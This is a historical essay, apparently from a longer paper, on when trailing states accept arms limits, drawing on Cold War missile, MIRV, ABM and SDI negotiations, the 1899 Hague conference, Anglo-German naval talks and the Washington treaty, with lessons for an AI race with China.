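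Did the Soviet Union gain from refusing in 1964? If it had accepted a freeze with 300 launchers against 800, it would have had 27% of the two countries' total. In 1972 it had 61%. That is a gain of 34 percentage points, so refusal paid off unless the Soviet leaders thought that eight years of racing were worse than losing 34 points. (This treats every launcher as equally valuable, which is obviously crude.)

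But the refusal worked out so well for the Soviet Union largely because the United States decided it had enough launchers and stopped building them. Halpern thought it could add 1,000 a year. At half that rate, it would have had about 4,800 by 1972, and the same Soviet build-up would have produced only 25% of the combined total, slightly less than the freeze offered. Soviet leaders could not have known in 1964 that the Americans would stop. How well a trailing state does without an agreement depends heavily on whether the leading state keeps building.

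### Could something else explain the change?

The Vietnam War may have delayed a deal, but it can't explain both why Moscow refused a freeze and why it later signed one. The war did damage relations, and Kosygin told Johnson in 1967 that he saw no chance for disarmament while the conflicts in Vietnam and the Middle East continued. But Moscow had objected to the freeze in 1964, before the sustained American bombing of North Vietnam began in March 1965. In 1968, with the war still going on, it agreed to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and to strategic arms talks. It signed the Interim Agreement only weeks after the United States had mined North Vietnamese harbours.

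Khrushchev's removal by his colleagues in October 1964 probably helps to explain the growth in Soviet military spending as a whole, but it doesn't explain why Moscow turned down one freeze and accepted another. According to the CIA, the new leadership under Leonid Brezhnev ended Khrushchev's policy of restraint in military spending. However, Khrushchev was still in power when Soviet negotiators rejected the earlier freeze, and Brezhnev signed the later one in 1972. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1968 that Khrushchev had begun the missile build-up himself and that his successors had generally followed the programmes they inherited, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968).

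The invasion of Czechoslovakia mainly delayed the talks, since the Soviet Union was willing to negotiate both before and after it. The Soviets had proposed that the talks begin on 30 September 1968, but the American government postponed them after the Soviet Union invaded on 20 August. In September, the White House sent Moscow a set of principles for limiting missiles, and the Soviets accepted them with some additions.

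In 1964 the Soviet Union strongly objected to NATO's planned nuclear fleet, and the end of that plan removed one obstacle to agreement. By early 1967 the United States had accepted draft treaty language that barred the transfer of nuclear weapons to any recipient, including a multilateral force. Moscow still did not answer the American proposal of March 1967.

The most serious rival explanation is satellites, which Coe and Vaynman credit for the 1972 agreement, because they replaced the inspectors that Soviet negotiators had complained about. Tsarapkin's hint in 1964 is good evidence for this view. Halpern also thought secrecy about missile sites was losing its value to Moscow because American surveillance had already exposed so much.

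But the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Khrushchev remarked in 1963 that both sides could already photograph each other from space, and American intelligence on Soviet missiles was excellent by 1964. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on it. After that, both the technology and American officials' willingness to trust it changed.

Early in 1967, the United States proposed a deal that each side would verify with its own intelligence instead of inspectors. If inspectors had been the only obstacle, the Soviet Union should have been eager to begin talks. It took more than a year to agree to them, and in that time it drew nearly level in launchers. The Arab-Israeli war and a dispute over missile defence may also have contributed to the delay. Still, the Soviet Union would most likely have refused the inspectors that a freeze required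 in 1964, and would most likely have refused a three-to-one disadvantage even without inspectors.

Moscow may have been waiting for a deterrent it could trust rather than for parity, which happened to follow soon afterwards. By late 1967, American officials estimated that the Soviet Union could kill 80 to 100 million Americans in retaliation for an attack, compared with 25 to 35 million in early 1965. Halpern, however, believed that Moscow already felt able to deter a general war in 1964 but wanted more, because inferiority weakened its position in political disputes such as the one over Berlin.

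Expectations also changed at about the same time. In October 1968 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had reached its best strategic position since the war, but that planned American missiles and defences threatened to erode it. They thought Moscow might want arms control to save money and to protect what it had gained. The Soviet Union had already been short of resources in 1963, but it was still building up its forces then, and a freeze would have denied it the chance to catch up.

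Bargaining theory predicts this pattern even if parity has no special importance, because a state's response to a freeze depends on whether it expects to gain or lose ground. The Soviet Union reached parity just as it began to worry about losing ground, so its record fits both explanations. The record also includes no period when Soviet leaders were far behind and clearly believed they would stay there, which is the position many American writers now attribute to China. Johnson and McNamara thought Soviet leaders were in that position, but those leaders acted as though they could catch up.

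## Limits on a weapon that the rival builds better: missile defence, multiple warheads and SDI

Soviet leaders turned down a freeze on missile launchers when they knew how to build many more. New technology was a harder problem, because American engineers could be years ahead and extra spending might not close the gap. Between 1967 and 1989, Soviet leaders faced this problem with missile defences, missiles that carry several warheads, and an American plan for defences in space. They asked for limits on all three, but only at certain stages of development and on certain terms.

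### Kosygin at Glassboro

Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems of the 1960s were designed to track incoming warheads with radar and destroy them with nuclear-tipped interceptors. Such a system can threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Suppose a surprise attack leaves a state with 100 of its 1,000 warheads. Those 100 could still destroy the attacker's cities, which should be enough to deter the attack unless the attacker has a defence that can stop most of them.

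The Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile system around Moscow by 1966, before the United States had decided to deploy one. In June 1967 Johnson met Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and pressed him to begin talks on limiting these systems. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin said that offensive weapons had caused far more tension than defences, and he was shocked by a speech in which Robert McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones. Earlier that year Kosygin had told British officials that nuclear war would be neutralised if every country could perfect its missile defences (National Security Archive, 1967).

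Kosygin said he would agree to consider offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara replied that this was what the United States wanted, and Johnson repeated this on both days. Kosygin still wouldn't name a time or place for talks. At lunch on 25 June he also gave the Vietnam War as a reason to wait, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, adds that Kosygin had no authority from the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, to bargain with Johnson, and that Moscow was still waiting for parity in missiles.

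The Soviets had so many reasons to refuse that it's hard to tell how much their head start in missile defence mattered. But it can't have made a limit more attractive to them, because a ban would have required Moscow to give up a system it was already building, while the United States would have given up only a plan.

The refusal also helped produce the programme that Moscow later wanted to stop. Johnson had held off deploying a full ABM system in the hope of an agreement. Later in 1967, under pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his administration chose to deploy a light one, according to the National Security Archive. In 1969 the new president, Richard Nixon, replaced it with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites, 19 radars and several hundred interceptors.

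### Why Moscow changed its mind

By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was worrying that ABM systems were destabilising. In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, thinks the White House may have expected a refusal, which would have helped it get Congress to fund Safeguard. But the Soviet delegation quickly showed interest and confirmed its acceptance in August.

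These terms were good for the Soviet Union because it could keep the system it had, while the United States would have to give up the Safeguard sites meant to protect its missiles. When the Americans offered a choice between a complete ban and the defence of capitals, the Soviet Union still chose capitals. In March 1971 the Americans proposed four American sites and one Soviet site, which the Soviet delegates thought absurd.

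According to the Defense Department's *SALT II*, the ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors at each, one to defend its capital and one to defend a field of long-range missiles. The treaty banned defending the whole country, as well as developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one at a missile field in North Dakota, whose defences Congress soon shut down.

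Fear of American technology seems to have contributed to this change. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Nixon in November 1969 that the Soviet system was still rudimentary and that the United States could build a more extensive one. Soviet negotiators expressed concern about Safeguard and proposed that the treaty explicitly ban nationwide defences, which the Americans readily accepted. If the Soviet government had only wanted to save money on its own defences, it could have stopped building them without asking for such a clause.

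But the Soviet Union was also losing confidence in its own system. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had greatly scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they had recognised that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. If so, American offensive missiles did as much as American defences to make a limit attractive, because even a Soviet lead in missile defence might not have protected Moscow.

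Some accounts credit Western scientists with teaching their Soviet colleagues that defences were dangerous, but the timing makes it doubtful that this is the whole explanation. *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), an American briefing paper, reports that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the argument for years at international meetings and understood it well enough to publish rebuttals. They may have accepted it later, but probably partly because the weapons had changed.

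Safeguard was frightening mainly because of what it might become. In January 1971 two of Nixon's advisers told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that in the worst attack they could foresee for 1979, a four-site version would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence at all. They also thought that Congress might cancel it. The Soviet Union could have waited to see whether that happened, but it made a concession to get a treaty, which is fairly good evidence that it took the programme seriously.

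The Soviet Union gave up its freedom to keep adding missile launchers. *Nixon and Arms Control* reports that in December 1970 Moscow formally proposed settling missile defence first and leaving offensive weapons until later, which would have let it carry on modernising its missiles. Kissinger had opposed a separate deal because he wanted to use Safeguard to restrain the Soviet build-up. In a compromise in May 1971, the United States accepted a separate treaty on defences, and the Soviet Union accepted some limits on offensive weapons alongside it.

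Moscow therefore accepted the launcher freeze of 1972 partly in exchange for the ABM Treaty. This weakens the explanation that it signed simply because it had reached parity. When Moscow refused Johnson's proposed freeze in 1964, the United States had not yet decided to deploy a missile defence, so Washington had less to offer in return.

### Multiple warheads and the two half-bans of 1970

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. MIRVs defeat missile defences cheaply, since 100 missiles with ten warheads each give the defender 1,000 warheads to intercept. They also make a first strike more tempting. If both sides have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker has to use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. If each missile carries three accurate warheads, the attacker could target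 all 1,000 with 400 missiles and keep 600 in reserve.

Johnson approved the American programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union followed about four or five years later.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First flight tests | August 1968 | summer 1973 |
| First deployment | 1970 (Kieninger gives 1971–72) | 1974 |

In April 1970 the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no on-site inspections.

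The Americans had been testing for 20 months and finished that summer. A test ban would have left them with a nearly proven design, which they could have kept making and storing. Soviet engineers, who had not begun flight tests, would have had no good way to learn whether their own design worked. If the treaty had later collapsed, the United States could have installed its warheads while the Soviet Union was still preparing its first test.

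The Soviet proposal would have kept the American warheads out of the silos while the Soviet Union ran the tests it needed. If that treaty had collapsed after a few years, the two sides might have started roughly level.

What each kind of ban does to the follower depends on who has finished testing when it takes effect:

| | Neither side has tested | Only the leader has tested | Both have tested |
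|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on tests alone | neither can finish a weapon | only the leader has one to deploy | both can deploy |
| Ban on deployment alone | both can develop one | the leader waits while the follower catches up | neither can deploy |

Inspection gave each side another reason to prefer its own plan. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but they could not show how many warheads a missile carried or what a factory was making. According to the official American account in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the United States wanted to limit the activities that were easiest to verify, while the Soviet Union offered to limit ones that nobody could verify without inspectors.

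That account leaves out how the American offer came about. Kieninger shows that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to deploy MIRVs, so they designed a proposal that would satisfy Congress and included the inspections because they knew the Soviet Union would refuse them. Other American officials wanted a real ban. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) told his superiors at the State Department that a MIRV ban with very low ABM levels would best serve American security. Nixon's outside advisory committee on arms control believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

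We therefore can't tell from the 1970 exchange whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a complete ban. The advisory committee noted that Washington had never offered a ban on flight tests without on-site inspection. When Moscow renewed its own proposal that November, the committee suggested adding a test ban to it, according to a report in the National Security Archive. The combined ban would have covered testing, production and deployment.

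A better opportunity had come in 1969, when the Americans had flown only seven MIRV tests on their land-based missiles. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to propose that both sides "stop where we are", with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Nixon forbade him to present the plan. The Soviet delegation didn't raise MIRVs in the first round of talks either. Smith thought it might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to bring the subject up, but the Soviet government may not have been very interested in a ban.

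### The leader asks for a freeze

By 1973 the White House wanted to restrict MIRVs. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more or heavier warheads, so the United States stood to lose its advantage once the Soviet Union mastered the technology. As early as 1969, American arms control officials had calculated that 400 of the largest Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against American silos.

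That spring, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* set out several options for Nixon, who chose a freeze on land-based MIRVs. The United States would stop at 350 missiles with multiple warheads and the Soviet Union would have none, although it could keep its larger total number of missiles. Leonid Brezhnev flatly rejected this in May, shortly before Soviet tests began. Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

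In March 1974 Brezhnev proposed an equal ceiling of 1,000 MIRVed missiles for each side, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kissinger objected that the Americans had finished perhaps 80% of their programme while the Soviet Union hadn't started deploying, so the United States would have to stop for five years while its rival caught up. He was right, and that was roughly what Brezhnev wanted. In November the two sides settled on an equal ceiling of 1,320, high enough for both to keep deploying.

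As with missile launchers in the 1960s, the leader had offered a freeze and the follower an equal ceiling. In the MIRV case, timing also mattered. While the Americans were ahead and expected to stay there, they didn't want a ban. By the time they began to fear Soviet MIRVs, the Soviet Union was too close to having them to give them up. Nixon and Kissinger had refused to trade away the American lead, but it lasted roughly four years, and from 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

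A trailing state could still accept a limit after the leader has tested a weapon, if the limit stopped the leader from using what it had learned or gave the trailing state time to learn the same things. The leader has little reason to offer either kind of limit unless it already expects to lose its advantage.

### SDI and the laboratory

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) explored lasers, interceptors and sensors, many of them designed for use in orbit, intended to help destroy missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of defences in space, but in the mid-1980s officials in Reagan's administration argued for a looser reading that would have allowed much of this work.

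Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to hold the United States to the strict reading and confine SDI to the laboratory. *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates to the President's Assistant*, sent to the White House early in 1987, enclosed an intelligence paper that listed Gorbachev's two principal aims in arms control: to stop SDI and to deflect Reagan from his whole programme of rearmament and opposition to Soviet influence. Success would have made it easier for Gorbachev to modernise the economy while keeping the country a superpower.

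The Soviet Union also had an unusual amount to lose if SDI worked. By the paper's count, ballistic missiles carried well over 90% of its intercontinental nuclear weapons. A defence that stopped missiles but not bombers would have harmed the Soviet Union more than it would a state with a more varied force.

The paper argued that Gorbachev was mainly playing a political game, and that his campaign for radical disarmament could weaken Western support for new weapons even if he never signed anything. Talks can serve this purpose, but Gorbachev went on to sign major agreements even though he had not stopped SDI, so the paper seems to have underestimated how much he wanted the agreements themselves.

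Gorbachev made his largest offer to Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. He proposed to halve both sides' long-range nuclear forces and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and by the second day the two men were discussing abolishing all nuclear weapons. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and test space-based defences only in laboratories. Reagan was willing to accept the ten years but not the restriction to laboratories, because he thought it would kill SDI. The meeting ended without an agreement.

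Reagan had promised to share the finished defences with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him, and pointed out that the United States wouldn't even share dairy equipment. This was another commitment problem, because the Soviet Union could not have made the United States keep the promise once the defences worked.

In Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI race, a trailing state can win over a reluctant leading state with concessions. Gorbachev offered Reagan enormous concessions to limit SDI and failed. Reagan hoped that SDI would free people from depending on the threat of retaliation, and he saw it as insurance against cheating after disarmament. A leader who values a technology that highly may not accept limits on it in exchange for any concession.

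Gorbachev then gave up the condition in stages. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles without requiring a limit on SDI. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped the demand that a treaty on long-range weapons wait for a deal on space defences, although Moscow reserved the right to withdraw from the treaty if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. The two countries signed the long-range treaty in 1991.

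By then SDI looked less threatening. It had produced nothing ready to deploy, and Congress had cut its budgets and resisted the looser reading of the ABM Treaty. Soviet scientists, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, argued that decoys and other countermeasures would defeat a space-based defence at a fraction of its cost. As Gorbachev came to expect less harm from an unrestricted SDI, he valued a limit on it less. He also badly wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, so technical reassurance alone doesn't explain the change.

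### When the follower wants a ban

These cases make more sense if we compare what each side already had with what the limit would have stopped.

| Limit | American position | Soviet position | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on ABM systems, 1967 | no decision to deploy | building a system at Moscow | declined to set a date |
| ABM defence of capitals only, 1970 | Safeguard planned, not operational | Moscow system, which it could keep | accepted |
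| Ban on MIRV tests and deployment, with inspectors, 1970 | tests nearly complete | no flight tests | refused, and offered to ban production and deployment |
| Freeze on land-based MIRVs, 1973 | already deploying | about to test | refused |
| Space defences confined to laboratories, 1986 | research under way | research under way | proposed it |

The Soviet Union was most interested in a limit when the Americans had not yet deployed the technology and the limit would let it keep or finish its own work. This explains its opposite positions on testing. In 1970 it wanted to leave MIRV tests unrestricted because it still needed to run them. In 1986 it wanted to confine tests of space-based defences to the laboratory, where its own research could continue but the Americans could not prove their more ambitious designs.

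Moscow's interest in limits also depended on a current fear of the American programme. It showed little interest in ABM limits before the United States had an ABM programme, and it stopped insisting on SDI limits when SDI faltered. A trailing state's request for a ban may therefore be sincere but short-lived.

These conditions give the leading state little reason to agree, since they require it to stop while its rival continues. The ABM Treaty succeeded partly because Congress was so reluctant to fund Safeguard that Nixon might never have been able to build the system he was trading away, whereas Reagan still believed he could build SDI.

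## Limits accepted by states that could not afford the race

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was far behind but expected to catch up, so its refusals to accept limits are weak evidence of how a state behaves when it expects to fall further behind. Russia in 1898, Japan in 1921 and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev were closer to that position, and all three proposed or accepted limits. They are the best historical support for the idea that a China short of compute would want a deal. Germany before the First World War is a useful comparison because it trailed Britain at sea but thought it was gaining.

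### Russia tries to avoid buying new guns

In the 1890s French engineers developed a field gun that absorbed its own recoil, so its crew didn't have to push it back into place after each shot. According to the historian Stevenson, the 1894 prototypes could fire up to 22 rounds a minute. By Easter 1898 France and Germany had improved their artillery, while Russia and Austria-Hungary still faced the expense of doing so.

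Russia's war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested that Russia and Austria agree not to buy new guns, since neither would gain on the other if both bought them. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, objected that Austria would refuse and that the offer would make Russia look short of money. He proposed asking all the powers to economise instead, according to the Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), a New Zealand newspaper's summary of a London report.

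Witte had noticed that when a state offers to stop racing because it can't keep up, the offer may reveal its weakness and so give its rival a reason to carry on. A general appeal for peace hides the motive better than a private offer to one neighbour.

The story probably oversimplifies Russia's motive. It comes largely from Witte, who had an interest in taking credit. Nikolaev and Pavlova's *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative* (2025) lists Russia's economic lag alongside the threat from Japan, unrest at home and the growing peace movement. Russia could afford the next round of the race but worried about having to pay for one round after another. In 1898 it gave a special commission 27 million roubles to start re-equipping the army with a quick-firing gun, according to Military Review's *The latest military programs of the Russian Empire*.

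In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II invited the powers to a conference, which met at The Hague the following year. The public expected disarmament, but Russia only wanted to stop the growth of armaments without upsetting the balance of power, as Hawkins (1986) notes in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*. Its delegates proposed freezing peacetime troop numbers and army budgets for five years, and naval budgets for three.

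According to *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, by the American delegate Holls (1900), the Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, said his country was being unselfish because it called up less than 30% of its young men, while some other states called up twice that share. Russia did have more room to expand its army, but Gilinsky also wanted to exempt Russian troops in Central Asia and on the Amur, where Russia faced Britain and Japan.

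The German delegate, General Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that his country was getting richer and that taxes weren't crushing it. German law already provided for a larger army each year until 1902 or 1903. He also argued that troop numbers were a poor measure of strength, since a state could become much stronger without adding soldiers, by building railways and fortresses or training its reserves. Every member of the military subcommittee except Gilinsky agreed that it would be very difficult to freeze only troop numbers. The conference settled for a resolution that lower military spending was highly desirable.

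Germany could afford to keep growing its army, so its refusal isn't surprising. The refusal by Sweden and Norway is more informative. Their delegate, Baron de Bildt, warmly supported the Tsar's aims but explained that Sweden was replacing a two-century-old system that most of its army units still followed. He could not agree to keep that system for even five years. Although weak and with no wish to race, the state refused a freeze that would have left it with an obsolete army.

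The Russians seem to have understood this problem with their own weapons. They proposed a freeze on muskets, under which each state would keep its existing type. For field guns they proposed an equal ceiling set at the best model in use, which states with worse guns could still adopt. Their representative explained that the powers all had much the same musket, while their artillery differed greatly in quality. Russia was behind in artillery, and the ceiling would have let it catch up. It would have spared Russia a later purchase, but not the one Kuropatkin had hoped to avoid. No state voted for the ceiling, and Russia itself abstained.

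The delegates also voted on a ban on automatic muskets, which no army had yet adopted. Nine states voted in favour, six voted against and six abstained. Russia was the only great power in favour, and it was joined by Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Persia, Siam, Spain and Switzerland. Germany, Britain, Italy, Austria-Hungary and the United States voted against, as did Sweden and Norway. Most of the supporters could expect to copy such a weapon rather than invent it. The Soviet Union later showed a similar interest in banning weapons that the Americans would build first.

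Russia's enthusiasm for arms limits didn't last. After losing its war with Japan in 1905, it opposed them in principle, according to the Russian historian Istyagin. It was weaker than it had been in 1898, but now it had a fleet to rebuild, and a freeze would have kept it at its lowest point.

### Germany asks for British neutrality

Germany was strong on land in 1899 but far behind Britain at sea. Its economy gave it reason to expect this to change. Between 1893 and 1913, the German economy grew by 90% and the British by 56%, as Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) point out in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*.

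Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, thought Germany should refuse to negotiate until the fleet was complete. Naval strategists of the time commonly believed a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning a battle. A treaty signed before the German fleet reached that size would have left Germany with an expensive fleet that was still too small.

In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Lord Haldane, to Berlin with an offer meant to slow the German naval programme. Kaiser Wilhelm II had already taken British interest in talks as proof that his fleet was frightening London, so the offer made him more confident in the programme.

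The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was willing to recommend giving up the essence of a new bill to enlarge the navy, but only if Britain guaranteed absolute neutrality, according to a 1915 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Germany's first draft would have committed each country to at least benevolent neutrality if the other went to war. Britain offered only to make no unprovoked attack and to avoid an aggressive policy, according to a German account in Papers Past's *German Diplomacy*. Both reports appeared during the war, when each side was blaming the other for it. Bethmann later softened his demand, making neutrality depend on who the aggressor was, but *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War* finds that Britain still refused firm assurances.

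Germany was willing to accept naval limits, but only in return for British neutrality, an extremely large concession. British neutrality could have decided a war between Germany and France, so it was worth far more to Germany than a few battleships. Germany could hold out for it because it thought it was gaining at sea.

Germany may have become more willing to accept naval limits as its fleet's prospects worsened. Britain outbuilt Germany after 1912, and the German government turned its attention to the army. In 1913 and 1914 the two countries settled several colonial disputes, though not the naval ratio, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Pre-WWI Imperial German Navy Strategy* (2016). Tirpitz claimed after the war that he had accepted a fixed ratio of 6 to 10. His claim is weak evidence, because by then he had good reason to present himself as reasonable, but it is consistent with what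 we would expect from a trailing state that no longer thinks it is catching up.

### Japan accepts 60%

In 1921 Japan was building towards a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, called it absurd to think that Japan would try to compete with the United States, and said he would not insist on the full programme. But he added that "our relatively inferior navy cannot lead the way in reduction", according to a July report in Papers Past. In an October interview, in Papers Past's *Washington Conference*, he said again that the countries with the strongest armaments should reduce theirs first.

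The United States went first in November, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed, at the opening of the Washington conference, a ten-year halt in building large warships and a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Katō accepted the proposal in principle because of the financial burden on Japan and the value of cooperating with the United States, according to *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* from JACAR, Japan's official archive.

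In a message he dictated for the Navy Ministry that December, Katō argued that a country can't fight without money and that only the United States could lend Japan enough for a major war. Japan therefore had to avoid fighting the United States, and it could not win a building race against a country with much more industry. If he expected an unlimited race to leave Japan with half the American tonnage, a 60% ratio was a gain of ten percentage points, in addition to the money saved. Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo also welcomed the savings, telling the Japanese parliament that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and keep a small surplus, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

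Japanese naval planners wanted a fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one. They used much the same rule as Tirpitz, that an attacking fleet needed to be one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as the Japanese at 70%, and 1.67 times as strong at 60%. The planners therefore thought Japan could defend its own waters at 70% but not at 60%.

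Hughes knew how far Japan would retreat because American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading Tokyo's telegrams. Late in November they decoded instructions to try for 70%, then 65%, and finally to accept 60% if Japan could get limits on Pacific bases in return. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* shows that Hughes was already pressing Tokyo through his ambassador not to insist on changing the ratio. He learned from the telegrams that he could safely hold firm. We therefore know from the final ratio roughly the worst terms that Japan would accept, which is unusual in arms control history.

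The ban on new fortifications made the ratio much easier for Japan to accept. Without strong bases in Guam and the Philippines, the American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from its dockyards. A smaller Japanese fleet could then do much of what the planners had wanted a larger one to do. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

The leading states had their own reasons to stop. British ministers feared being drawn into a global arms race if the conference failed, according to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, and the American Congress had called for naval cuts. Katō may have overestimated how many ships the Americans would have built, but he had to decide before he could find out, and he judged the race by what American industry could build.

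### Why Japan left

Katō died in 1923, and many officers had never accepted his reasoning. The best known, another admiral named Katō Kanji, had argued for 70% as an adviser at Washington. He was chief of the Naval General Staff in 1930, when the powers met in London to limit cruisers and other smaller ships. A telegram published by the U.S. State Department reports his view that Japan had already given up parity and that 70% was the minimum compatible with its security. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi signed a treaty that gave Japan slightly less than 70% overall, and in November an ultranationalist shot him.

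Opponents of the treaties then gained control of Japan's navy. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London after the other powers refused to set equal upper limits. The Washington limits expired at the end of 1936.

Japan had still not caught up with American industry, so the change was mainly in what its leaders wanted and expected. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan was less interested in cooperating with the United States and more likely to fight it. The United States had also built fewer ships than the treaties allowed for much of the 1920s, which made the race look easier than Katō Tomosaburō had feared. Japanese designers hoped to gain an advantage with battleships so large that American ships of the same size could not pass through the Panama Canal.

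Katō was right about the race. By 1941 the Japanese navy had about 70% of American strength but expected only about 30% by 1944, and some of its leaders saw this as a reason to go to war soon. A state can leave a limit because it becomes too optimistic, then find that it is losing the race.

### The Soviet Union gives up more missiles

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so 69% of the missiles destroyed were Soviet.

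The Soviet Union led in the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, at least by number, so an equal ceiling of zero required it to destroy more of them than the United States did. People often cite these cuts as concessions by a state in decline. They are evidence that a state with a failing economy will give up a military lead, which isn't quite the same as a trailing state accepting its rival's lead.

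The exchange was also less one-sided than it looks from the numbers alone. American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while Soviet missiles of this type could not reach most of the United States. In 1981, Reagan first proposed eliminating the main missiles on both sides, but the Americans had not yet deployed theirs, and Moscow refused. By 1987, Moscow could get deployed American missiles removed in return for its own.

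Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic pressure mattered much more in Gorbachev's decision to sign limits than most scholars had assumed. Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960 and worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. By the CIA's estimates, which many economists consider too generous, the Soviet economy peaked relative to the American one in 1970, at 57% of its size.

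A difference of one percentage point in annual growth would reduce a 57% share to about 52% in ten years. Brooks and Wohlforth give several reasons why this was worse than it sounds. Soviet goods were so poor that an official growth rate of 3% may have meant no real growth. With only two superpowers, anything the Soviet Union lost went to its main rival. The Soviet Union had also always been the challenger, so its leaders were used to measuring success by how quickly they were catching up.

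Wohlforth adds that standard realist theories, which explain foreign policy mainly by power, predict that a declining Soviet Union would appease the United States. Other scholars answer that decline left Moscow with several options, and that Gorbachev's choice depended on new ideas about security, some of them from Western scientists and scholars. Brooks and Wohlforth don't deny that these ideas mattered but think they caught on largely because the old policy had become too expensive.

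The timing fits poorly with an explanation based on decline alone. The Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, although its growth had been slowing for two decades. One reply is that leaders recognised the problem late. In the version of the decline argument that Trachtenberg sets out in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, top policymakers began to agonise over decline only in the early 1980s. But Gorbachev took power just a few years later, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of his arrival from the effect of that recognition.

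Decline probably explains why almost any Soviet leader in the late 1980s would have wanted to spend less on the rivalry. It explains less well why Gorbachev accepted such unequal cuts and intrusive inspections, since a more suspicious leader could have saved money by cutting forces without a treaty. Nuclear weapons made either choice safer and, as Brooks and Wohlforth note, made retreat easier for Moscow to accept.

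### Expectations, price and time

| Case | Expected trend | What it wanted in return | Response to limits | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1898–99 | falling behind | savings | proposed a freeze | opposed limits after 1905 |
| Germany, 1912 | gaining | British neutrality | refused | may have accepted 60% by 1914 |
| Japan, 1921–22 | falling behind | ban on new Pacific bases | accepted 60% | gave notice in 1934 |
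| Soviet Union, 1987 | economy falling behind | removal of American missiles | accepted a ceiling of zero | treaty ended in 2019 |

Whether a state expected to gain or fall behind explains these cases better than cost alone. The three states that feared falling behind sought or accepted limits, and the one that thought it was gaining refused. Cost doesn't separate them as well, because Germany also found its fleet expensive, and Britain worried about the cost of a race in 1921 even though it had one of the two largest navies. But four cases chosen for their fame can't establish a rule. Historians also infer what leaders expected partly from how they behaved, which may make the match look closer than it was.

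The concessions that trailing states wanted in return also mattered. Japan asked the United States not to build bases that Congress might never have paid for, while Germany asked Britain to stay neutral in a European war. A trailing state's willingness to accept a limit is of little use if the state wants something in return that the leader can't give up.

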